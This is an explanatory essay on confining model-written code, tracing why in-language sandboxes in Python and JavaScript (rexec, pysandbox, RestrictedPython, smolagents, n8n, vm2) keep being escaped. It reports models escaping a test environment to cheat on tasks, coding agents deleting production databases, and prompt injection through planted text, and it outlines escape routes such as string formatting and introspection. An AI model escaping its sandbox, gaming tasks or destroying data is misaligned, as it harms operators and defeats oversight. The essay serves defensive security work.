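# Why language-level restrictions fail to contain model-written code

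## What it means to confine model-written code

Model-written code is code that an AI model generates and a computer runs without a person checking it first. For example, a user asks a chatbot for the average of some figures, the model writes a short program, the product runs it, and the user sees only the answer. Confining this code means limiting what it can affect while it runs. A sandbox is any arrangement that does this, and an escape happens when code inside it gains an ability that the sandbox should have denied.

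Sandboxes differ mainly in where they check a program. Some products check inside the programming language: they reject programs that contain forbidden names, or give the program restricted versions of the usual functions. Others let the program use the whole language and rely on the operating system to block what it should not do. Checks inside the language have failed repeatedly in Python, JavaScript and Lua. Explaining why requires some background on how a program gains access to a file.

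### Where model-written code runs today

Chatbots with a code tool are the most familiar case. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Code Interpreter*, the model writes Python, runs it in a "fully sandboxed virtual machine", and rewrites failing code until it works. ChatGPT uses the same tool to analyze data in files that people upload, according to *OpenAI Code Interpreter* on the tutorial site Real Python. Anthropic offers a comparable tool for its Claude models, which run Python and shell commands in a container without internet access.

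Coding agents also edit a programmer's project and run commands, often on the programmer's own laptop. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's agent, Codex, has no network access by default, and on a local machine the operating system typically restricts it to the current project folder. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask for approval.

A third group of agents uses tools by writing Python. Ordinarily, a model names a tool and its arguments in a fixed format, and the application makes the call. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, bases its smolagents library on the view that code works better, because a program can nest one action inside another or store a result for later use. In *Secure code execution*, a 2025 guide to the library, the company concedes that writing code also gives the model more room to act on the user's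 system and so carries more risk.

In workflow products such as n8n, people connect services and add steps in JavaScript or Python. They may write those steps themselves or paste in code that a model wrote, and n8n runs both the same way.

### From a line of code to the kernel

Suppose a company runs a web application where customers upload spreadsheets and ask questions about them. One customer asks for the total of a column. A model writes a ten-line Python script to add it up, and the application runs the script inside its own process. That process can also open every other customer's files, and it holds an API key, a secret string that identifies the company to an outside service so that the service can bill the company for its use.

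The script starts as source code, which is text. A runtime is the program that executes code in a given language, such as CPython for Python, V8 for JavaScript or the Lua interpreter for Lua. It reads the text, checks that it is well formed, translates it into simpler instructions and carries them out. The web application in the example is itself a Python program, so the runtime is already there, and the script runs in it alongside the application's own code.

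The runtime executes in a process, the operating system's unit for a running program. A process has a region of memory, a set of open files, and a user identity that determines what it may do. Adding numbers happens entirely in the process's memory.

An ordinary process cannot open the spreadsheet by itself, however, because it has no direct access to the disk. It has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls the disk, the network card and the creation of other processes. It checks the identity of the process and any further limits on it, then grants or refuses the request. A rented cloud server usually has another layer below the kernel, the hypervisor, which divides one physical computer into several virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, and the hypervisor restricts that kernel to its share of the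 hardware.

The kernel applies permissions to whole processes. When the web application's process makes a system call to open a customer's file, the kernel cannot tell whether the company's own code or the model's ten lines made the call. The API key is even more exposed because it is already in the process's memory. Code can read it there without making a system call, so the kernel cannot block the read.

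### What the script needs and what the process can do

Authority is what running code can do: which files it can open, which network addresses and credentials it can use, and which other programs it can start. In the spreadsheet example, the process has far more authority than the job needs.

| | What the script needs | What the process can do |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read one spreadsheet | Read and change every customer's files |
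| Network | Nothing | Connect to any address the server can reach |
| Credentials | Nothing | Use the API key |
| Other programs | Nothing | Start any program open to the application's user account |
| Computing | A moment of processor time, memory for one sheet | Use whatever the machine gives the application |
| Result | Hand back one number | Send anything anywhere |

By default, the script has everything in the right-hand column. One remedy is to move valuable things out of its reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to assume that agent-generated code can read any secret in its environment, and so to keep the application's main API key elsewhere. The environment gets a weaker key that can only connect it to the service. Where the code has to use an outside service, a broker outside the sandbox adds the password to approved requests as they leave. Moving a password from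 a secure store into the environment would help little, since the code could read it there.

Something similar happened with PandasAI, a library that turns plain questions about data into Python, which the application then runs. PandasAI filtered the generated code for dangerous operations before it ran. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the company's security testers got past the filter. Their prompts made the model write code that reached functions the filter's developers had not considered, in libraries that the permitted libraries had loaded. The testers could then run commands of their choice on the machine.

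The repair was slow. An outside researcher publicly reported a problem in April 2023. NVIDIA reported more problems in June 2024, and the maintainers released a first fix that July. On 20 November 2024 the maintainers confirmed that the fix stopped the original demonstration. Five days later NVIDIA sent them an updated demonstration showing that there were still ways around the filter. In February 2025 the flaw received the number CVE-2024-12366, its identifier in a public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. The maintainers also released an extension that runs the generated code in a container, and NVIDIA regards this kind of separation as the only dependable boundary.

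### Two places to put the check

A language-level restriction is a limit that the runtime, or code running in it, enforces in the same process as the host application. The host is the application or machine outside the sandbox, which the confined code must not control. The restriction may be a denylist, which names what is forbidden, or an allowlist, which names the only things permitted. OS-level isolation is a limit that the kernel or a hypervisor enforces from outside the process. The term here covers both containers and virtual machines.

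For the spreadsheet script, a language-level restriction might mean scanning the ten lines and rejecting them if they mention networking. OS-level isolation would mean running the script in a separate process that can access one file but has no network access and no key, so it wouldn't matter whether the script mentions networking.

The local executor in smolagents is a fairly ambitious language-level restriction. The 2025 guide describes an interpreter that Hugging Face built from scratch to break the model's program into elementary operations and carry them out one at a time. It refuses any import that the developer has not authorised, raises an error on any operation it does not know, and stops loops that run too long. This allowlist is much stricter than a search for bad words. Even so, the guide acknowledges that the executor is not completely secure and that no local Python sandbox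 can be. Code with permission to use an image library could fill the disk with pictures without breaking any rules. Hugging Face's current documentation, *Python code executors*, is more direct, saying of the local executor, "It is not a security sandbox", and referring anyone with untrusted code to executors that run elsewhere.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has checks in both the application and the operating system. Permission rules in the application decide whether a tool may run at all. For shell commands, the operating system can also limit file and network access. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that every program a command starts inherits these limits. An application that only inspects a command before approving it cannot control what the command then launches in this way. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files, however, are subject only to the permission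 rules.

A separate process does not by itself provide OS-level isolation, as n8n shows. In version 1, if an administrator leaves "task runners" switched off, users' scripts run in the main n8n process. In "internal" mode, the scripts run in a separate process but under the same user identity as n8n, so the kernel gives them the same access as n8n and only the language-level restrictions confine them. In "external" mode, they run in a separate container. n8n's *Set up task runners* warns that without external mode, anyone who can edit a workflow could read the database, the encryption key, stored credentials and environment variables. n8n has deprecated internal mode and plans to remove it.

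The same flaw in n8n's Python step could do much less damage with external runners than with internal ones. According to *CVE-2026-27494* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the step failed to block access to certain built-in objects, and a user who could edit workflows could escape from it. The attacker could take over the entire n8n host with internal runners, then the default, but might reach only other tasks running in the same place with external runners. That is still a real harm, particularly if those tasks belong to other people.

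The trusted computing base is all the code that must be free of exploitable faults for a boundary to hold. For a language-level restriction, it includes the filter, the runtime, every library the confined code can reach, every object the application hands over, and the underlying kernel. If the boundary is outside the process, a fault in the runtime or a library gives the attacker only that process's permissions. The boundary then depends on the kernel, the container software or the hypervisor, which also have faults.

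Comparing such faults by their published severity takes care. CVSS, a standard formula, scores a vulnerability from 0 to 10 according to how easy it is to exploit and how much damage it does. OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, gives an escape from the smolagents executor a score of 7.6, or "High". A second entry, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026), describes the escape in almost the same words but gives it 9.9, or "Critical". Unlike the higher score, the lower one is based on the assumptions that a user has to do something for the attack to work and that the damage stays within the scope of the vulnerable component. The disagreement about scope comes close to a disagreement about whether the executor was a boundary at all.

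### Why the code may be hostile

Confinement would matter much less if models wrote only what their users wanted. Making models more reliable is worthwhile, but it is a separate task from confining their code. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, explains that an aligned model can still do something dangerous if nothing around it prevents this, and that an attacker who has manipulated the model gains nothing if the system blocks the action. Model-written code can be hostile for three reasons.

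**A person has planted instructions in what the model reads.** This is called prompt injection. The spreadsheet in the running example might contain a cell of text telling the model to include every customer's files in its answer, and a model cannot reliably tell such text from its user's request. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) records an escape from the smolagents executor that works only if the attacker uses prompt injection to trick the agent into writing the malicious code. The hacking contest Pwn2Own had a category for the same situation in Berlin in 2026. According to Rashidi, contestants had to attack a coding agent during ordinary use, through something they controlled such as a web page or a code repository, and talking a model into bad output did not count. They demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three targets, which were Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. If a product is open to the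 public, an attacker may not need to plant text, because they can type the request themselves.

**The model pursues its task by a forbidden route.** Hugging Face's 2025 guide lists four ways harmful code can arise: model error, a compromised model, prompt injection and misuse by the public. It does not include a model that breaks the rules on its own initiative to complete its task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, largely in an attempt to cheat on their tasks. The episode shows that a model can do this without being told to. But those models were running with reduced safeguards on tests that asked them to exploit software, so the episode is weak evidence of how often a model would try anything similar on a simple task such as adding up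 a column.

**The model makes a mistake.** In the spreadsheet example, a script might save its result over the customer's original file. Coding agents have done worse. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code when a small set-up error on a new laptop led the agent to treat the live site as disposable. It erased the site and a database holding years of course material, Fortune (2026) reported, and Grigorev needed Amazon's support staff to help recover the data. In April 2026, a Cursor agent deleted the production database and backups of a small software company, PocketOS, with one call to its cloud provider, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Both agents used authority they already had, so even a perfect sandbox would have allowed the same deletions if it contained the same credentials.

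It is hard to separate mistakes from forbidden routes. An agent that tidies up files nobody mentioned may have misread its instructions or ignored them. Rashidi cites an experiment of about 7,500 runs that measured how often coding agents do harmless but unrequested things during a legitimate task. Claude Code did so in 0.0% of cases when a sentence in the prompt stated what it had permission to do, and in 17.1% without that sentence.

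The three reasons do not demand equally strong confinement. A script that deletes the wrong file by accident won't try another way if a filter blocks it, so even a crude denylist may stop it. An attacker who has planted instructions will try another way, and so may a model that is set on finishing its task. Both can already run code, because the agent is designed to, whereas an intruder on an ordinary server must first find a way to do so. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that the agent has access to the inside of a container and tests only whether it can get out.

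That leaves open why language-level restrictions keep failing in three languages with quite different designs, even after years of repairs, and whether capable models find the failures faster than people do.

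## Python: forbidding names does not limit what code can reach

Most language-level restrictions in Python rest on the idea that code can do no harm if it cannot name anything harmful. For example, a program normally opens a file by calling the function `open`, so a sandbox might remove that name to keep the program from opening files. Programmers have built sandboxes on this idea since the 1990s, and others have kept escaping from them, most recently in products that run model-written code.

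### Names and reach

A name in Python is an entry in a table. When a program uses the name `open`, the runtime looks it up in the table to find the function. Deleting the entry leaves the function in memory, because the host application and the runtime still need it. Code can still reach the function through any other reference to it.

Python code can reach an object in many ways, even if the object's name is forbidden. Every value links to its type, and types link onward to much of the runtime. A running program can follow these links, which programmers call introspection. Debuggers, testing tools and many ordinary libraries depend on introspection, so Python's developers can't remove it without breaking them.

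Suppose a filter left the spreadsheet script with only the numbers in one column and a function for adding them. The script could still reach anything connected to those values by links, in any number of steps. Deleting names removes starting points but leaves the links intact. If any remaining value leads eventually to a function that opens files, the script can open files without using the word `open`.

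A denylist of names is the easiest rule to write, and it blocks only the dangers its author thought of. An allowlist is safer, but it fails when a permitted item does more than the list's author knew, as happened with the libraries PandasAI permitted.

A syntax-tree filter checks a program before it runs. The runtime turns the source code into a tree whose nodes each represent a construct, such as a loop, an import or a function call, and the filter rejects any program whose tree contains a forbidden node. This is better than searching the text for forbidden words, because odd spacing or a comment cannot disguise a construct. But the tree records only how the program is written. It does not contain the values the program computes when it runs, and it stores anything between quotation marks only as text.

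Designers now often combine these rules. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about medicines by writing small Python programs to search its sources. Its filter bans nine kinds of node, including `while` loops, classes and several features for running tasks concurrently. The programs may import only four standard modules and use only a short list of built-in functions. They reach the search tool through a proxy, a stand-in object that passes on ordinary requests and refuses those that would start introspection. The designers evidently did not think that banning constructs was enough, since they added the proxy to prevent an attacker from working back from the search tool into the host process.

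### From rexec to pysandbox

Python once came with a sandbox. *Restricted Execution*, a chapter of the official documentation, describes a "padded cell" in which trusted code could run untrusted code with limited permissions. The rexec module supplied restricted versions of the functions and statements that run code and import libraries. The Bastion module wrapped objects so that untrusted code could use only some of their parts.

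Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, disabled the rexec and Bastion modules in January 2003. In his announcement, *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py* (van Rossum, 2003), he cited reports of serious security problems beginning with Python 2.2 and said that the project lacked the resources to fix them. Older versions had known problems too, but he wrote that the new holes were "big enough to drive an airplane carrier through". He had already been inclined to drop rexec. In an earlier message, he judged that it was "never going to be safe" and doubted that it was much use otherwise. Willian passed that message on to the developers of the graphics program Blender in *Security and the rexec module*.

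Python 2.2 introduced "new-style classes", which brought built-in types and programmers' own classes into one system and gave running code new ways to inspect and use both. The rules of rexec predated those links. *Challenge* (van Rossum, 2009) quotes an exchange in which the core developer Martin von Löwis remembered that the restricted mode had survived repeated attacks until new-style classes "hit an artery". Van Rossum remembered a different attack better, in which the confined code got the supervisor to call one of its own functions with arguments that the confined code had chosen. A filter on the names that confined code uses could not have stopped this attack, because the trusted code named the function.

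The withdrawal of rexec caused problems for PostgreSQL, a database that used it to let ordinary users write functions in Python. Reifschneider, Lane and van Rossum discussed the consequences in *Expect problems with PL/Python and Python version 2.2.3+ & 2.3+*. Without rexec, PostgreSQL would have to reclassify Python as an untrusted language, open only to people with full control of the database. Lane expected this to make Python much less useful in PostgreSQL.

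Attempts at a replacement began within a few years. In *doc for new restricted execution design for Python*, Cannon (2006) asked for comments on a design meant to let web pages in Firefox use Python instead of JavaScript. In February 2009 a programmer known as tav proposed another approach, which used functions to hide sensitive objects, and offered dinner to the first person to break it. Cannon (2009) quoted the terms in a reply, *Challenge*. The sandbox, safelite.py, gave people a tool for reading files, and to win, they had to find a way to write a file. Crashing Python or using up the machine's memory did not count.

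The same afternoon, tav (2009), in *Challenge*, announced that Victor Stinner, a French programmer, had won the dinner by using a built-in function that the sandbox had left available. tav also posted a corrected version, but more breaks followed that night. In one, which tav (2009) called "beautiful", the attacker replaced a common built-in function with their own. The sandbox's trusted code then called the replacement and passed it the object the sandbox was supposed to protect.

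Stinner concluded that tav's idea was promising and built pysandbox on it, publishing version 1.0 in June 2010. He tested it partly by letting a bot on a French Python chat channel run whatever code people sent. The bot's main users were hackers trying to escape the sandbox.

While working on it, Stinner also examined a Python sandbox from Google App Engine, a service that runs other people's web applications, and found seven vulnerabilities in an hour. According to *Challenge* (Stinner, 2010), Google replied that he had misunderstood the sandbox's purpose. The real sandbox was in the operating system, and the Python code only imitated it so that developers could test their programs at home.

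The first vulnerability in pysandbox appeared after three months. Python keeps its built-in functions in a dictionary, which maps keys to values, and confined code could alter that dictionary to disable the sandbox's own checks. Stinner wanted to replace it with a protected type, but CPython required a real dictionary, so he had to block the ordinary operations that change dictionaries, including deleting an entry, which Python programmers do all the time. Just after that fix, someone found another way to change the same dictionary.

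For a while the repairs seemed to have worked. In March 2012, Stinner (2012), in *Add a frozendict builtin type*, told a sceptical colleague that pysandbox had no known vulnerability. He also conceded that it was mostly a denylist, so any omission would be a vulnerability, and that it was not ready for real programs. In autumn 2013, contestants in a security challenge targeting pysandbox found two new vulnerabilities in less than a day. One used a function that has nothing to do with opening files. Its error message for badly formed code quoted the faulty line, and an attacker could make it quote lines from any file on the disk. The other used Python's record of an error to reach the application's own variables from the confined code.

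Stinner fixed both and then gave up on the sandbox. In *The pysandbox project is broken*, written in November 2013, Stinner (2013) explained that the error message had convinced him that blocking the functions that open files could not be enough if unrelated functions gave access to files indirectly. Somebody would have to audit all the code behind those functions to make the sandbox secure. He estimated this trusted computing base at more than 126,000 lines of C, the language in which most of CPython is written, counting only two directories of CPython's source. He thought a single bug anywhere in that code was enough to break the sandbox.

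He also thought pysandbox was unusable. Each release made it harder to write Python inside the sandbox. The application could not share its objects with the confined code, and users could not switch off individual protections because the sandbox needed all of them. He wrote that it was no good for anything more complex than evaluating "1+(2*3)". He had started a redesign that ran the code in a separate process, but every object had to be converted to plain data to pass between processes. He advised putting the whole Python process inside an external sandbox.

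Python's other core developers had come to much the same view. According to Coghlan (2014), in *Reviving restricted mode?*, when they removed rexec they effectively decided that sandboxing was hard enough for operating systems and that Python would not attempt the harder problem of doing it within one process. Coghlan added that a sandbox that denies everything is fairly easy to build but fairly useless. Allowing partial access is harder, because code can often use one kind of access to gain more than anyone intended.

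### The code behind a string

In April 2016, the programmer Jon Ribbens invited Python's developers to break a new sandbox named "unsafe", which analysed the syntax tree and replaced Python's function for looking up the parts of an object (Ribbens, 2016, *Challenge*). Four days later, Stinner (2016), in *Challenge*, wrote that blocking lookups and analysing the tree was "not enough" and reported many problems. In one, a trusted library function performed a forbidden lookup and passed the result back to the confined code.

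Stinner also had a broader objection. Ribbens's sandbox gave programs full use of strings, Python's type for text. The C code behind strings and text characters ran to 20,156 lines, and Stinner asked whether Ribbens had carefully reviewed all of them.

The best reply came from another developer, D'Aprano (2016), who pointed out in *Challenge* that confined code cannot call arbitrary lines of C. It can only use the operations that strings offer, and there are 44 of those, excluding any whose names start with an underscore. Somebody could go through all 44, allow those that return strings and block any that give access to the application's variables. If an operation only ever returned "true" or "false", what it did internally would not matter, unless the C code had a memory-safety bug.

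This seems right about the line count. Most of those 20,156 lines are no use to an attacker unless they contain a memory-safety bug. But the proposed audit sorts operations by what they return, and it would misclassify one that Stinner had already found within minutes. That operation is string formatting, which fills the gaps in a template, for example to put a total into a sentence. In Python, a template can refer to part of a value as well as the value itself. The formatting code looks that part up inside the runtime, without calling the sandbox's replacement lookup function, and returns an ordinary string. A syntax-tree filter doesn't catch the lookup either, because it is written inside quotation marks.

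Stinner said at the time that his example was not a full escape. It has turned into several since:

- In 2023 the maintainers of RestrictedPython, a library that lets applications accept programs in a subset of Python, found that formatting exposed objects the library was meant to protect. NVD's *CVE-2023-41039 Detail* covers every version known at the time.
- The web server software Zope guarded one formatting method and missed a closely related one, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2075*.
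- Jinja, which fills in templates for web pages, caught direct calls to the formatting method but missed an indirect one. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1475* gives the flaw 7.8.
- In September 2026 formatting came back in RestrictedPython. An application that exposed Python's string module, or its formatter, could let confined code reach files and run commands, as GCVE's *Restrictedpython*, a list in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, records. The 2023 advisory had already named the same formatter.

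RestrictedPython and Zope both belong to the Zope Foundation, but Jinja is a separate project. The danger was publicly known by the time of the later cases. Carelessness alone does not explain why developers missed it, because Python offers the feature in several forms, and fixing one does not fix the others.

### Executors that run model-written code

Security advisories from 2025 and 2026 describe flaws of this kind in n8n, RestrictedPython and Hugging Face's smolagents. An application can use RestrictedPython to restrict code written by a model or a person.

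| Product | Published | Severity | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RestrictedPython | 23 Jan 2025 | 7.9 | Bug in CPython itself | 8.0 |
| smolagents | 27 July 2025 | 7.6 or 9.9 | Approved modules and functions gave access to more | 1.17.0 |
| smolagents | 3 Sept 2025 | 7.6 | Incomplete check of special attributes | 1.21.0 |
| n8n | 26 Dec 2025 | 9.9 | Bypass of the original Python sandbox | 2.0.0 |
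| n8n | 18 Jan 2026 | 8.5 | String formatting and error handling | 2.3.5, 2.4.2 |
| n8n | 4 Feb 2026 | 9.9 | Not disclosed | 2.4.8 |
| n8n | 25 Feb 2026 | 7.1 or 9.9 | Some built-in objects left open | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 |
| smolagents | 27 Mar 2026 | 2.1 to 10 | Incomplete repair of the September 2025 flaw | None listed |
| n8n | 29 Apr 2026 | 7.5 | Not disclosed | 1.123.32, 2.17.4, 2.18.1 |
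| n8n | 16 June 2026 | 8.5 | Improper input validation | 1.123.48, 2.21.8, 2.22.4 |
| n8n | 16 June 2026 | 5.0 | Bypass of the syntax-tree filter | 2.25.7, 2.26.2 |
| RestrictedPython | 8 July 2026 | 8.3 | One kind of function argument left unchecked | 8.3 |
| RestrictedPython | 16 Sept 2026 | 8.4 | Formatter that bypassed the guards | 8.4 |

The smolagents executor had this problem even though its interpreter was built from scratch. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025), the July 2025 flaw let attackers run any code they liked using modules and functions that the executor allowed. This is probably because only the interpreter is new, while the numbers, strings, functions and modules it handles are still CPython's own, with all their links to other objects.

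The check on special attributes, which Python uses for its internal workings, also had gaps. JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001434277* (2025), from the security company that found the problem, lists all versions before 1.21.0 as affected. The repair was incomplete, and NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* traces the flaw of March 2026 to three functions in the same file. Severity scores for this flaw vary widely. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 2.1 under the newest version of the CVSS formula and 6.3 under the previous one, while Tenable's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) lists 10. Hugging Face did not respond to the people who reported the flaw. It states in its documentation that the executor is not a security sandbox, so it may see little urgency in such a report, though this is a guess.

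Hugging Face used to make stronger claims for the interpreter. An earlier version of its guide described it as "designed for security" and said that the company had used it widely without ever observing damage. That is weak evidence, since ordinary use rarely includes attempts to escape. For maximum security, Hugging Face recommended running the code on a remote service, saying this would make it "impossible" for the code to affect the user's machine. But the results still have to be sent back, and GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* includes a 2025 flaw in how smolagents unpacked them. The format it used can carry instructions as well as data, so a malicious result could run code on the user's machine. smolagents now accepts only plain data by default. Stinner had faced a related problem in 2013, when using a separate process forced him to convert every object.

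n8n's experience shows what happens when developers replace one language-level restriction with another. Its first Python step used Pyodide, a version of CPython that runs inside a JavaScript runtime. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68668* (2025), a user with permission to edit workflows could break out and run commands on the host with n8n's own privileges. Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node* reproduces n8n's advisory, which recommended a newer Python runner with "a more secure isolation model". Version 2.0.0 made this runner the default.

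An advisory for the replacement followed twenty-three days after the Pyodide advisory. NVD's *CVE-2026-0863 Detail* describes an escape through string formatting and error handling, much the same two features that had caused problems in Ribbens's sandbox and pysandbox. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0863* (2026) scores it 8.5, and AhnLab's *N8n Security Update Advisory* lists the affected versions. In February, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25115* (2026) reported another escape. The flaw in built-in objects followed three weeks later. NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* lists its score as 7.1 under CVSS 4.0, while GitLab lists 9.9 under CVSS 3.1.

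GitLab's *CVE-2026-42234* (2026), from April, and *CVE-2026-49444* (2026), from June, record escapes into the runner's container. On the same day as the June CVE, GitLab's *GHSA-jwm3-qcfw-c5pp* (2026) reported that programs could get past the syntax-tree filter and read the runner's own variables. That makes seven advisories for one feature in under six months. Some of them reflect closer attention, since researchers look harder at a product after the first few finds, and an executor with no advisories may be one that nobody has examined. An advisory also shows only that an escape was possible, not whether anyone used it against a customer.

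Two of the three flaws in RestrictedPython came from newer parts of the language. The library relies on guard functions that check each access to an object, so confined code must not define anything with a guard's name. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55830* (2026) explains that the library checked three kinds of function argument for such names but missed a fourth, which Python had added in 2019. Confined code could therefore replace a guard with its own function. What an attacker could then do depended on the application.

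The January 2025 flaw was a memory-safety bug in CPython, in a feature added in Python 3.11 for handling several errors at once. RestrictedPython's maintainers removed the feature from their subset, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-22153* (2025), and argued in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1874* (2026) that the proper fix belonged in Python itself. New-style classes had broken rexec in a similar way. A filter's maintainers do not control the language it filters, and Python gains features every year.

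### The argument and its weak points

The case against restricting Python from within has three premises:

1. Python lets running code inspect the objects it holds, so what code can reach does not depend on the names it can use.
2. A program that does useful work needs many permitted features, and some of them do more than they appear to.
3. One overlooked route is enough for an escape, because the confined code shares a process with the host application.

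The defender therefore has to check every permitted feature and every combination of them, while an attacker needs to find only one mistake.

The first premise is a fact about Python that nobody in these disputes denied. D'Aprano used his audit to dispute the second. He was right that the amount of C code exaggerates the problem, but the history of formatting suggests that even 44 operations are hard to judge correctly.

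He also answered the third premise by pointing out that operating systems have exploitable bugs too. It seemed unfair to him to hold Ribbens to a higher standard than Apple or the developers of Linux. This is a good point, since one mistake in a kernel can also be enough. The third premise is therefore not enough by itself to establish that OS-level isolation is any better. The comparison depends on how hard the mistakes are to find and what an attacker gains from each one. Mistakes in the early Python sandboxes were easy to find. safelite.py lasted an afternoon, and after three years of repairs to pysandbox, contestants found two holes in it in less than a day.

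Checks inside Python can still be useful if they have a smaller job. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small models, removes dangerous names before running code, but its security analysis reports that several kinds of attack remain possible and recommends a container for production use. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work directly on the numbers inside neural networks, relies on the operating system to limit what the agent's process can reach and uses a guard inside Python only to measure how much it computes. Agents often start Python with an option that would have skipped the guard, so *WeightBench* moved it to a place where that option has no effect. One other option still bypasses the guard, and an audit sets aside any run that uses it. Missing such a run would spoil a measurement, which is much less serious than giving the agent control of the machine.

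### How small the language has to be

A strict allowlist works if the language it permits is small enough. A language with only numbers, arithmetic and a few functions that take and return numbers has no way to follow a link from a value to its type, so the first premise no longer holds. The second mostly fails too, because one person could read the code for every permitted function. Code limited to this much of Python could safely add up the column in the spreadsheet example, as long as something else limits time and memory, since even a short formula can produce a number too large to compute. Time limits are awkward to enforce from inside Python. Stinner had to remove pysandbox's timeout because it did not work on long calculations in C.

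In 2016, the sceptics and the optimists more or less agreed about a language this small. Stinner thought reducing Python to a calculator was a waste of time. D'Aprano agreed completely, and joked that he hoped the allowlist would include subtraction and multiplication.

Even a language that does little more than a calculator can be risky. asteval, a library that evaluates Python expressions for other applications, accepts far less than the full language. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1195* (2026) reports an escape from it with a score of 8.4, again caused by string formatting. One case can't establish exactly how much of a language is safe to allow, but it suggests that string formatting is already too much.

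Most people want more than that from model-written code. They ask for charts, or for sales grouped by month, and models have learned to answer with ordinary Python and its large libraries. Every prohibition makes some legitimate programs fail, so developers are under pressure to relax the rules. smolagents has a setting that authorises extra imports. *Autonomous AI Agents*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, warns against using it and advises limiting the generated Python to logic, maths, text handling and tool calls, with a specially written tool for any database or internet access. This is sensible, although text handling can itself be a risk. Each extra import also lets the code do more. One of the 2026 advisories for smolagents concerns web-request functions, which confined code could use to send requests from the host's position on the network.

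If a designer needs a confined language that can do more than a calculator, removing parts of CPython may work less well than using an interpreter built for that purpose or something like the PyPy sandbox, which passes every system call to another process for approval.

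## JavaScript: separating trusted and untrusted objects in one process

The Python sandboxes mostly took things away from a program. JavaScript developers have more often given untrusted code its own complete set of objects and put a checking layer between those objects and the host's. The code can then follow links between objects without restriction, because the links lead only to objects on its own side. This avoids the main weakness of forbidding names, provided that no host object crosses without a check.

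### Realms, proxies and the layer between them

A realm is a complete set of JavaScript's built-in objects. It includes the standard types for text, lists, functions and errors, and a global object that holds a program's top-level names. A browser creates a realm for every page and every frame inside it. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser on Google's V8 engine, can create several realms in one process.

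A list from one realm works much like a list from another, but it links to the built-in objects of the realm that made it. A host object is therefore dangerous to give to untrusted code even if it contains nothing secret, because the code can follow those links to the host's built-in objects and eventually do whatever the host can do.

A proxy is a standard JavaScript object that stands in for another object. When code reads, changes or calls the proxy, a function written by the proxy's creator runs first, and it can pass the request on, alter it or refuse it. A sandbox of this kind puts a proxy in front of every object that crosses between the realms:

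```
UNTRUSTED REALM         CHECKING LAYER           HOST REALM
script and its own      a proxy for each         application, its data
built-in objects        object that crosses      and built-in objects

calls a function   -->  checks the arguments -->  function runs
gets a proxy       <--  wraps the result     <--  returns a result
catches a proxy    <--  wraps the error      <--  or raises an error

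------------ one process, one set of permissions ------------
```

Suppose the company in the spreadsheet example rebuilt its application in Node.js and gave the model's script one function, which fetches a column. The column is a host object, so the layer has to wrap it, along with anything the script reaches through it, directly or indirectly. cmdresearch's *JS Sandbox Fundamentals* shows the popular library vm2 doing this, with special handling for a few properties through which a script could reach something dangerous.

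If the column does not exist, the host raises an error, which is also an object with links to the realm that created it. Some errors reach the script without passing through a proxy, so vm2 also rewrites the script before running it to add a check wherever the script catches an error.

Calls also go from the host to the script. The script gives the host a callback, which is a function to call later, such as when a file has finished loading, and the host passes values into it. JavaScript programs do this constantly, often through promises, which are objects that stand for a result that isn't ready yet. When the result arrives, the runtime itself calls the waiting function. If that call bypasses the proxies, the script may receive an unwrapped object, and a single one is enough for it to escape.

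### Node.js and AngularJS

Node.js has a vm module that supplies the separate set of objects but no checking layer. The official documentation, Node.js' *VM (executing JavaScript)*, describes the module as "not a security mechanism" and warns against running untrusted code with it. An older version, Node.js' *VM (Executing JavaScript)*, also stated that "sandbox" there meant only a separate context and carried no security guarantee. The module's name is probably misleading, since a virtual machine in the usual sense is a real boundary.

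AngularJS, a Google framework for building web pages, had a sandbox that its developers did not regard as a boundary either. AngularJS templates contain short expressions, which the framework replaces with values. The sandbox checked each expression to stop it from reaching the rest of JavaScript, but had no second realm to run it in. Researchers kept getting past the checks. According to Google's *AngularJS expression sandbox bypass*, the AngularJS team patched every published escape, from one by Mario Heiderich, fixed in version 1.2.0, to one by Gareth Heyes, fixed in 1.5.0. Google still declined to treat such escapes as vulnerabilities.

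In September 2016 the AngularJS team announced that it would remove the sandbox from version 1.6. In the announcement, reproduced in tutorialcoders' *Angular 1.6* (2016), the team explained that removal would not change an application's security, because anyone who built templates out of users' text was at risk with or without the sandbox. Removal would also make the code smaller and faster. When the developers deleted the sandbox, they gave another reason: people "kept relying upon it as a security feature". They hoped that removing it would make those people protect their templates properly.

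### vm2 up to its discontinuation

vm2 adds the checking layer that Node.js's own module lacks. The Czech developer Patrik Simek started it, and vm2's maintainers describe the layer as "a complex network of Proxies" in the same process as the application. Its attraction is convenience. A script can call the host's functions and get an answer at once, without the conversion to plain data that Stinner had to build when he moved Python into a separate process. vm2 offers a basic version, VM, and a larger one, NodeVM, in which scripts can also load the modules that the application allows.

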